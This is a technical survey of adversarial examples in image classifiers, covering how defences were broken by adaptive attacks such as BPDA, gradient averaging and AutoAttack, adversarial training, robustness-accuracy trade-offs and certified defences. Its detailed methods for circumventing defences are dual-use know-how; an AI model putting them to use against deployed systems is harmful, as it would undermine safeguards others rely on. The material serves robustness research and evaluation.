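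The group introduced backward pass differentiable approximation to deal with shattered gradients. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. A value of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change to it makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the real defence to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding had left the value unchanged. If this gradient points upwards, the attacker might raise the value by 0.02 per step. At 0.54 the rounded value is still 0.5, but at 0.56 it becomes 0.6 and the output changes. The method also works for other operations if the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly. Using the smooth function to compute the output as well as the gradient was much less effective, and sometimes failed completely.

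Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. In their own tests, images transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did, which was a warning sign. Athalye's group reduced accuracy to 30%, while a network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used in training was too weak to improve robustness much.

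Another defence randomly resized each picture and padded it with zeros. Its designers wrote that an attack covering many more of the possible random choices would be "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random samples of them reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

These results persuaded most researchers to test their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences that had been tested this way and used a wide range of ideas, and broke them all. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

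The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately destroyed the gradient. Each layer kept its k largest outputs and set the others to zero, so a tiny change to the picture could change which outputs survived. This made the loss jump at many points, and the slope between two jumps did not predict the loss beyond them. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each picture, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

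The Odds are Odd proposed a detector that added noise to a picture and rejected it if the logits shifted too much. It could catch PGD images because the network was unusually confident about them, and Carlini-Wagner images because they lay unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr's group chose a clean picture from another class and altered the picture under attack until its logits matched those of the clean one. The network then had ordinary confidence in the altered picture, which lay at an ordinary distance from the boundary. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these pictures, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

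Some defences had almost trivial weaknesses. One applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its outputs, which has no mathematical effect but makes the gradients unstable. Removing this operation broke the defence.

The usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They claimed only that the tests had not shown the ideas behind the defences to work, not that the ideas were worthless. All the defence designers who replied accepted that the attacks were effective.

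### Cleaning the picture first

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. PixelDefend, one of the ICLR defences, used an image-generating model to find a more probable image within the perturbation budget, on the theory that adversarial images are improbable. Its designers thought the process was too long to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

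Defense-GAN replaced each digit with the closest one its generator could produce. Athalye's group showed that the generator could also produce adversarial digits, which a perfect search for the closest match would leave unchanged. In practice, the search was imperfect and often altered them. The group's best attack succeeded 45% of the time, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partially.

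Later purifiers use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The purifier adds noise to the incoming picture to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise. This process is random and requires a very long computation, so it is easy to test badly. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews two re-evaluations. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed the gradient through the diffusion steps incorrectly and had purified each picture too few times. When they corrected both errors, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several purified copies. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion using the DiffHammer attack framework.

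The number of trials matters because an attacker can often try again. Suppose a purifier fails on a particular image 10% of the time. A single trial will usually miss the failure, but an attacker who submits the image 20 times has an 88% chance of success. Tramèr's group found a similar flaw in a randomised classifier that misclassified even clean images 5% to 10% of the time.

### A checklist and a standard attack

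In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned the lessons of these failures into a checklist. A defender should state what the attacker knows and can change, attack the complete defence, and publish the code and the trained model. Doubling the number of attack steps should not make the attack more successful, and a large enough perturbation budget should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Defenders should also try attacks that don't use gradients and never rely on FGSM alone.

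Another item on the checklist is to report results for each picture. Suppose one attack makes the model misclassify pictures 1 and 2 out of five, and another makes it misclassify pictures 3 and 4. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves only 20%.

Carlini and colleagues called their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned against following it mechanically. Some of the strongest defences did not meet every item, and a useless defence might meet them all. The results also depended heavily on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the list could get misleading results, and proposed a test that needs no tuning.

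Croce and Hein blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has not risen since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the image that produced the highest loss. This lets it explore the whole budget with large steps before refining the result with small ones. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

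Croce and Hein also designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

loss = −(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. Larger logits therefore can't flatten this loss the way they flattened cross-entropy in defensive distillation.

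Their test, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes
- a targeted version of FAB, the boundary attack described in the previous section
- Square Attack, a black-box method that masked gradients cannot mislead

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. These results don't support Talluri's claim that most of the models had been overestimated by that much.

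RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists the best known accuracy beside each AutoAttack score, so it can also record the result of a stronger attack.

### What a standard test misses

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. A month earlier, Tramèr's group had argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Akhtar and colleagues concluded from that work that attacks designed by hand for a specific defence are more effective. The two positions are compatible because AutoAttack can show that a defence fails but cannot prove that one is robust.

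Later work supports this reading. Guo and colleagues, whose results Talluri summarises, studied losses in which the gradient of one term overwhelms those of the others and sends the attack in a poor direction. Their attack, which handles the terms separately, was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In 2025 Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, at certain settings of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. The failure of the diffusion purifiers is the most serious recent case.

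Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, rather than using a single distance metric and perturbation budget. Under the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing.

Evaluation is arguably getting harder. A defender has to show that no attack works, and each new component adds another way for a test to go wrong. One of the thirteen defences Tramèr's group tested combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector, and standard attacks failed on it even when allowed unreasonably large perturbations. Talluri finds no single procedure that covers ordinary networks, randomised defences, models that handle both images and text, and AI agents. But Tramèr's group usually found that only one or two components of a complicated defence mattered, and that attacking those was enough to break it.

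AI agents may take over some of this work. In a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, which Talluri also describes, the best agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

### Is the white-box attacker realistic?

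Defenders often object that a real attacker would not know every detail of the system. One ICLR defence rebuilt images from small patches of clean ones, a process called quilting. Its designers thought it was crucial that the attacker could not see the random choices the defence made during use. After Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero, the designers replied that it might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how the quilting worked.

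Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a secret, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each picture meet both conditions. If the defence instead adds a fixed random vector to the network's output, an attacker can find the vector by comparing the observed output with the expected one, then subtract it. A network's weights are also a poor secret, because replacing them means training the network again.

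Hiding a network's weights often provides little protection. Grosse and colleagues had trained a network to assign adversarial images to a separate class. Carlini and Wagner attacked it without access to its weights by training a surrogate model on different images. They succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network. Papernot's group had already assumed an attacker with access to the network when they proposed defensive distillation, because adversarial images transfer between models.

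The objection is stronger when it concerns attackers' motives. Carlini and colleagues admit that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, and that limits on pixel changes do not match real threats very well. They still consider worst-case tests useful when there is no attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly.

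A defender may claim to stop only weaker attackers, and Carlini and colleagues insist that attack papers must then respect that limit. But the thirteen defences that Tramèr's group broke had all claimed white-box robustness, as had nearly all of those from ICLR 2018, so white-box attacks were a fair test of them.

In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no defence that was scalable, provably robust and effective against the range of attacks facing deployed systems that handle both images and text. Adversarial training had survived adaptive tests, but it lowered accuracy on clean images, scaled poorly to larger models and gave little protection against types of attack not used in training.

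## Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training puts adversarial images, with their correct labels, among the pictures a network learns from. Szegedy's group tried it in 2013, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. FGSM needs only one gradient per picture, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial images at every step of training. They minimised the average of two losses:

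½ · L(x, y) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(g), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, training on both terms cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Training on random noise was no substitute for training on adversarial images. The group trained one network on digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by 0.25, and another on digits with each pixel changed by a random amount of up to 0.25. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, respectively. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a noisy digit is hardly harder to classify than a clean one.

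For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, so the adversarial loss has a simple formula. If the label y is +1 or −1, s is the score and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, the loss is

log(1 + exp(ε · ‖w‖₁ − y · s))

With 784 weights of size 0.05 and a budget of 0.25, the term ε · ‖w‖₁ is 9.8. A correctly classified digit with a score of 5 has a loss of 0.007 in ordinary training and 4.8 in adversarial training. Once the score is well above 9.8, adversarial training puts little pressure on the weights. An ordinary penalty on large weights keeps shrinking them however high the score is, which may be why it worked badly. On the maxout network, even a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 left more than 5% of the training digits misclassified.

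### Why a single step misleads

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the 17.9% error rate with the same attack they had used in training. Mądry's group later tested a wide CIFAR-10 network with both the attack used in training and a stronger one, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
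| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin's group had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. They avoided the leak by stepping towards the least likely class instead of using the correct label. Their network still failed against an iterative attack.

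Tramèr's group found a deeper problem, called gradient masking. Training can distort the loss around the clean image so that a single gradient step produces a harmless change, even though more harmful changes exist within the allowed perturbation size.

Starting FGSM from a random point helps, but training can still fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in *Fast is better than free* (2020). A network can train well for many passes through the data, then lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD within a single pass, while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

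### The min-max problem

Mądry's group stated the goal as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average, over all training pictures, of [ max over r of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and r for any perturbation within the budget. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who looks for the worst perturbation of each picture. The outer problem belongs to the defender, who looks for weights that keep even those worst losses low. The training loop alternates between them:

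1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each picture.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take several PGD steps that raise the loss on each picture.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a little way down that gradient, and return to step 1.

Clean images serve only as starting points for the attack, whereas Goodfellow's objective gave them half the weight in the loss. Step 4 treats each perturbation as fixed, although it would change if the network's weights did. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when step 3 has found the true maximum, but PGD finds only a good local maximum, so the justification is approximate.

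Adversarial training with PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training because every PGD step needs its own gradient. Mądry's group used 7 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so each weight update took about 8 times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as much on MNIST. The method also needed large networks. A CIFAR-10 network with a tenth of the width reached only 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under PGD, and the smallest MNIST networks assigned every digit to the same class.

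The MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the group's strongest white-box attack, about twice the CIFAR-10 figure, even though the limit on pixel changes was much larger, at 0.3. MNIST is a special case because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't turn one into the other. Mądry's group inspected the network and found first-layer filters that applied a threshold to the pixels, which removes most of the perturbation, but no similar method works on photographs.

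### Better losses and more pictures

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two kinds of failure. A network may misread the clean picture, or it may read it correctly but have a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. The loss has a term for each:

L(x, y) + β · max over r of KL(p(x), p(x + r))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for a picture, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the list for the attacked picture differs from the list for the clean one. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack lowers the correct one's probability from 90% to 60%. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with β = 6 the loss is 1.46. The second term penalizes any change the attack makes to the network's probabilities and does not use the label.

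Raising β can lower clean accuracy without the intended gain in robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and was slightly lower at 6 than at 2.

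Some of the apparent benefit of new losses came from when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then declines, while it keeps rising on the training images. When they kept the weights from the peak, plain PGD training performed about as well as TRADES. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.4% for plain PGD training and 53.1% for TRADES, although the network trained with plain PGD was twice as wide.

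This robust overfitting suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network with and without extra photographs. The extra photographs raised its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. Later groups replaced the photographs with images generated by diffusion models. The table shows how these changes affected WideResNet-28-10, a medium-sized network, according to RobustBench.

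| Source of extra pictures | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| An early diffusion model | 2021 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| A better diffusion model | 2023 | 92.4% | 67.3% |

Generated images help more than one might expect, given that the diffusion models were themselves trained on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of original and generated images used to train a vision transformer. With only original images, it reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well.

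With so many images, larger networks and longer training also improve robustness. Wu's group, which used no early stopping, raised their smaller transformer's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5% by training it three times as long. A larger one, trained five times as long, reached 75.0%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They found that earlier groups had used more computation than their results required. Training at this scale still takes a great deal of computation. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, put the largest run on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, at 300 million different images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic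 operations.

### Cheaper training

Adversarial training can save computation by getting the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from a single backward pass through the network. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues updated both at once and repeated each batch several times, so that the perturbations built up as the weights changed.

Wong's group returned to FGSM with a random start and monitored accuracy under PGD so that they could stop training if it suddenly dropped. Their small CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 43.2% on RobustBench. *Make Some Noise* introduced N-FGSM, which replaces the random start with stronger noise and does not clip the result to the perturbation budget.

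N-FGSM is more stable, but it can still fail on unfamiliar data. *SORA* (2026) tested it at a budget of 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images from pathology slides. The network labelled 74.9% of clean images correctly, but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. The paper's method, which also accounts for the curvature of the loss, reached 84.9% and 35.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the difference in robust accuracy was much smaller, at 18.6% against 15.5%.

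Shrinking the images can further reduce the computation needed for adversarial training on full-sized photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did most of their training on 84-by-84 images, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224-by-224 ones, then moved to larger sizes. This let them train a very large transformer on 12 billion samples from the web.

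### Robust accuracy in 2026

The table gives the top entries on RobustBench and the higher scores that two other groups have published. An ordinary network scores 0% in both tests.

| Test | Network | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, first on RobustBench | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
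| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu and colleagues, first on RobustBench | December 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same two leaders for RobustBench. The leaderboard is behind on ImageNet, where the best published results are more than 11 points higher. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raised the ImageNet figure slightly further, to 71.5% under AutoAttack.

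*MeanSparse* (2024) takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its inner features around their averages. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the modified network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.3%, but RobustBench lists it at 73.1%, just below Bartoldson's network. The lower number probably comes from an attack stronger than AutoAttack, since RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under the strongest known attack.

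Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be approaching a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90% however much computation goes into training. They showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point. At the perturbation size allowed, the attack sometimes changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Such an image still counts as a failure in the test, although it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

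### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In 2018, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training can be unavoidable. Their argument uses artificial data. For example, each input might have one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only 0.03 in the direction of the label.

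The weak features are almost useless individually, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on such data. If it is 99% accurate on clean inputs, its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

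The proof is sound, but real pictures may not resemble these data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in 2020 that pictures of different classes are far apart. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 differs by about 0.21 in L-infinity distance, while the usual budget is 0.031, so an attacker cannot make the two pictures identical, even by altering both. A classifier that is accurate and robust on every picture in the data set must therefore exist.

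The remaining problem is finding such a classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. The experiments with generated pictures fit this view better than an unavoidable trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because the extra data raised both. The reply is incomplete, however, because it concerns pictures already in the data set, and Bartoldson's human test suggests that some of these are close enough to the edge of their class for an attack to push them out of it.

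In practice, robust networks have been less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench, all published by 2024, with that of ordinary networks. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

| Test | Against the best ordinary network | Against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | −12.0 | −7.6 |
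| CIFAR-10, L2 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | −17.9 | −8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The last column gives the fairer comparison, since the best ordinary networks often have much better designs, but for about half the networks Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design. Many of the robust networks were also trained on millions of extra pictures not used for their ordinary counterparts, so the figures probably understate how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

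*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a cleaner test, training three ImageNet transformers both with and without adversarial images. The ordinary versions reached 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% accuracy on clean images, and the robust versions on RobustBench are 8 to 9 points lower. The paper describes the loss as about 10%, which is correct relative to the original accuracy.

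Researchers can recover some of the lost clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, blends the outputs of two such ImageNet networks. On RobustBench, the blend has 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for a robust network of the same type alone.

Others try to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy during training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) scores this balance by averaging the two. One recent method scores 38.2 on CIFAR-100, with 52.1% clean and 24.3% robust accuracy. An ordinary network with no robustness would still score 36.5 if it had the 72.9% clean accuracy that Bunzel gives for a similar design. The paper also reports the harmonic mean, which is more sensible because it is zero whenever either accuracy is zero.

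### Beyond the attack used in training

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. CIFAR-10 networks trained on L-infinity attacks kept at most 6.7% accuracy when Zhong and Liu changed 20 pixels. The threshold filters in Mądry's MNIST network show why this can happen, since they erase a change of 0.3 to every pixel but not a change from black to white in a few pixels.

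Scaling up adversarial training helps against some attacks not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a large ImageNet network against L-infinity attacks only, yet it reached 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1 attacks, beating the earlier records by 14.2 and 12.9 percentage points.

Averaged over many kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, robust networks do better than ordinary ones, but they can do much worse in fog. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three robust ones. One explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

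Some earlier studies had found that robust networks classify images more like people do. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues put this to a hard test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the networks labelled differently. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a garbage truck. Ten people then chose between the two labels for each picture.

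Each network agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The average for the four networks was bound to be 50%, because each label a person chose matched one network of the pair and not the other. The experiment could have found that people consistently sided with one network, but it did not.

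The 17 other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, therefore give more informative results. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable only in a small region around each photograph, and these pictures lie outside those regions. Reznik's group tested no ordinary networks, so adversarial training may still bring a network's categories somewhat closer to ours.

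### Robustness without adversarial images

A few groups have tried to get the same protection without making adversarial images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalised large loss gradients on clean images, making the loss less steep around them. RobustBench lists the resulting ImageNet network at 79.4% clean and 53.8% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained network of the same type has 78.9% and 59.6%, so the simpler method achieves about nine tenths of the robust accuracy.

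In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues described a network of coupled oscillators. Each unit is a point on a circle, and its neighbours pull it towards their own positions, which should stop a small disturbance from growing. Before learning any labels, the network is trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. They reported 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, higher than any adversarially trained network in the table above.

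The oscillators start in random positions, so the attack averaged its gradient over 20 runs. Habibi's group also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 76.1%, and the black-box Square Attack, which reduced it to 81.8%. The group considered it a good sign that the black-box attack was weaker than the white-box ones.

In Habibi and colleagues' transfer test, adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the network's accuracy to 70.6%. The white-box attacks lowered it less, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.6%, below that of the best adversarially trained networks. An attacker who used all the methods on each picture might well lower it further, and Habibi and colleagues accept that a stronger adaptive attack might also do so.

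The robustness is also fragile. When the researchers let each oscillator move in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They have no theory that predicts which settings will work. RobustBench does not accept randomised networks unless they come with a proof, because randomness has often hindered attacks without making networks more robust.

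## Defences that come with a proof

Every defence described so far had been shown to work only against certain attacks, so a stronger attack could still defeat it. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular image within a given distance alters the classifier's answer. It covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of the difference between withstanding an attack and being provably robust. A small network still classified a picture of an 8 correctly after they attacked it with 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts, using a perturbation budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

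Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which they can prove that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the label. If the best attack leaves 50% of images correctly classified and the proofs cover 30%, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation calculates how far each neuron's output can move when every pixel value moves by up to the budget. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, where x and y are pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. Then x lies in [0.4, 0.6] and y in [0.1, 0.3]. The output is lowest when x is at its minimum and y at its maximum, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and highest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

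For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the rule is:

new centre = W · old centre + b

new half-width = |W| · old half-width

In the example, the centre is 0.8 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. A ReLU unit turns any negative end of an interval into zero. Repeating this for every layer gives an interval for each logit. If the correct label's lowest possible logit exceeds every other label's highest possible logit, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

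The intervals always contain the true range, but they are often much too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes 2x + y, which lies in [0.9, 1.5], and the next layer subtracts the first neuron from the second. The result is exactly 2y, so it lies in [0.2, 0.6]. Subtracting the intervals gives [−0.2, 1.0], three times as wide, because the calculation lets x be low in one neuron and high in the other. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and on an ordinary network the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

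If the two neurons were logits, the second would always be larger by at least 0.2, but the intervals would not rule out its being smaller. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error in the last layer by subtracting the formulas before computing any intervals. The ReLU units prevent them from doing the same in earlier layers.

Training can make the intervals much tighter. Gowal's group minimised a weighted average of two losses:

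κ · L(logits, y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case logits, y)

The worst-case logits combine the lowest possible value for the correct label with the highest values for all the others. Training starts with κ = 1 and a budget of zero, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises the budget. Wide intervals increase the second loss, so the network learns weights that keep them narrow. The table compares the accuracy certified using the intervals with the accuracy certified by a much slower exact solver for the same networks.

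| Data set and L-infinity budget | Intervals | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Training these networks to keep their intervals narrow makes them less accurate. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, an ordinary network labelled 51.2% of clean images correctly, while one trained with intervals labelled only 16.0% correctly. The interval-trained network's certified accuracy was 6.1% when each pixel value could change by at most one grey level. Under PGD with the same limit, an adversarially trained network was 30.0% accurate, but that figure came without a proof.

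### Convex relaxations and exact solvers

An exact solver determines whether any adversarial image exists within the budget. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once the solver fixes every unit's state, the network is linear and easy to analyse. The number of combinations can double with each extra unit, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Gowal's group limited the solver to ten minutes per image.

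Convex relaxations are a compromise between intervals and exact solvers. They enclose each ReLU unit's bent graph in a simple region with straight edges, which preserves some of the relations between units that intervals ignore. Modern verifiers use these relaxations to rule out many combinations of active and inactive units at once, then split the remaining cases into smaller ones.

Training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, although one would expect the opposite, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the loss change more abruptly, so it is harder to minimise. The best recent methods combine intervals with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues first train a teacher network on adversarial images.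 They then train a second network so that its probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the clean ones, and they add an interval loss so that the second network's robustness can be proved. Matching probabilities raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points compared with matching the teacher's inner features.

A computer-generated proof is only as reliable as the verifier, the program that produces it. Talluri notes that the SoundnessBench test suite revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

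### Randomised smoothing

None of these methods could handle full-sized ImageNet photographs in 2019. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this limit by certifying a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, instead of the network itself. Lécuyer and colleagues had already proposed the method, but with a much weaker guarantee.

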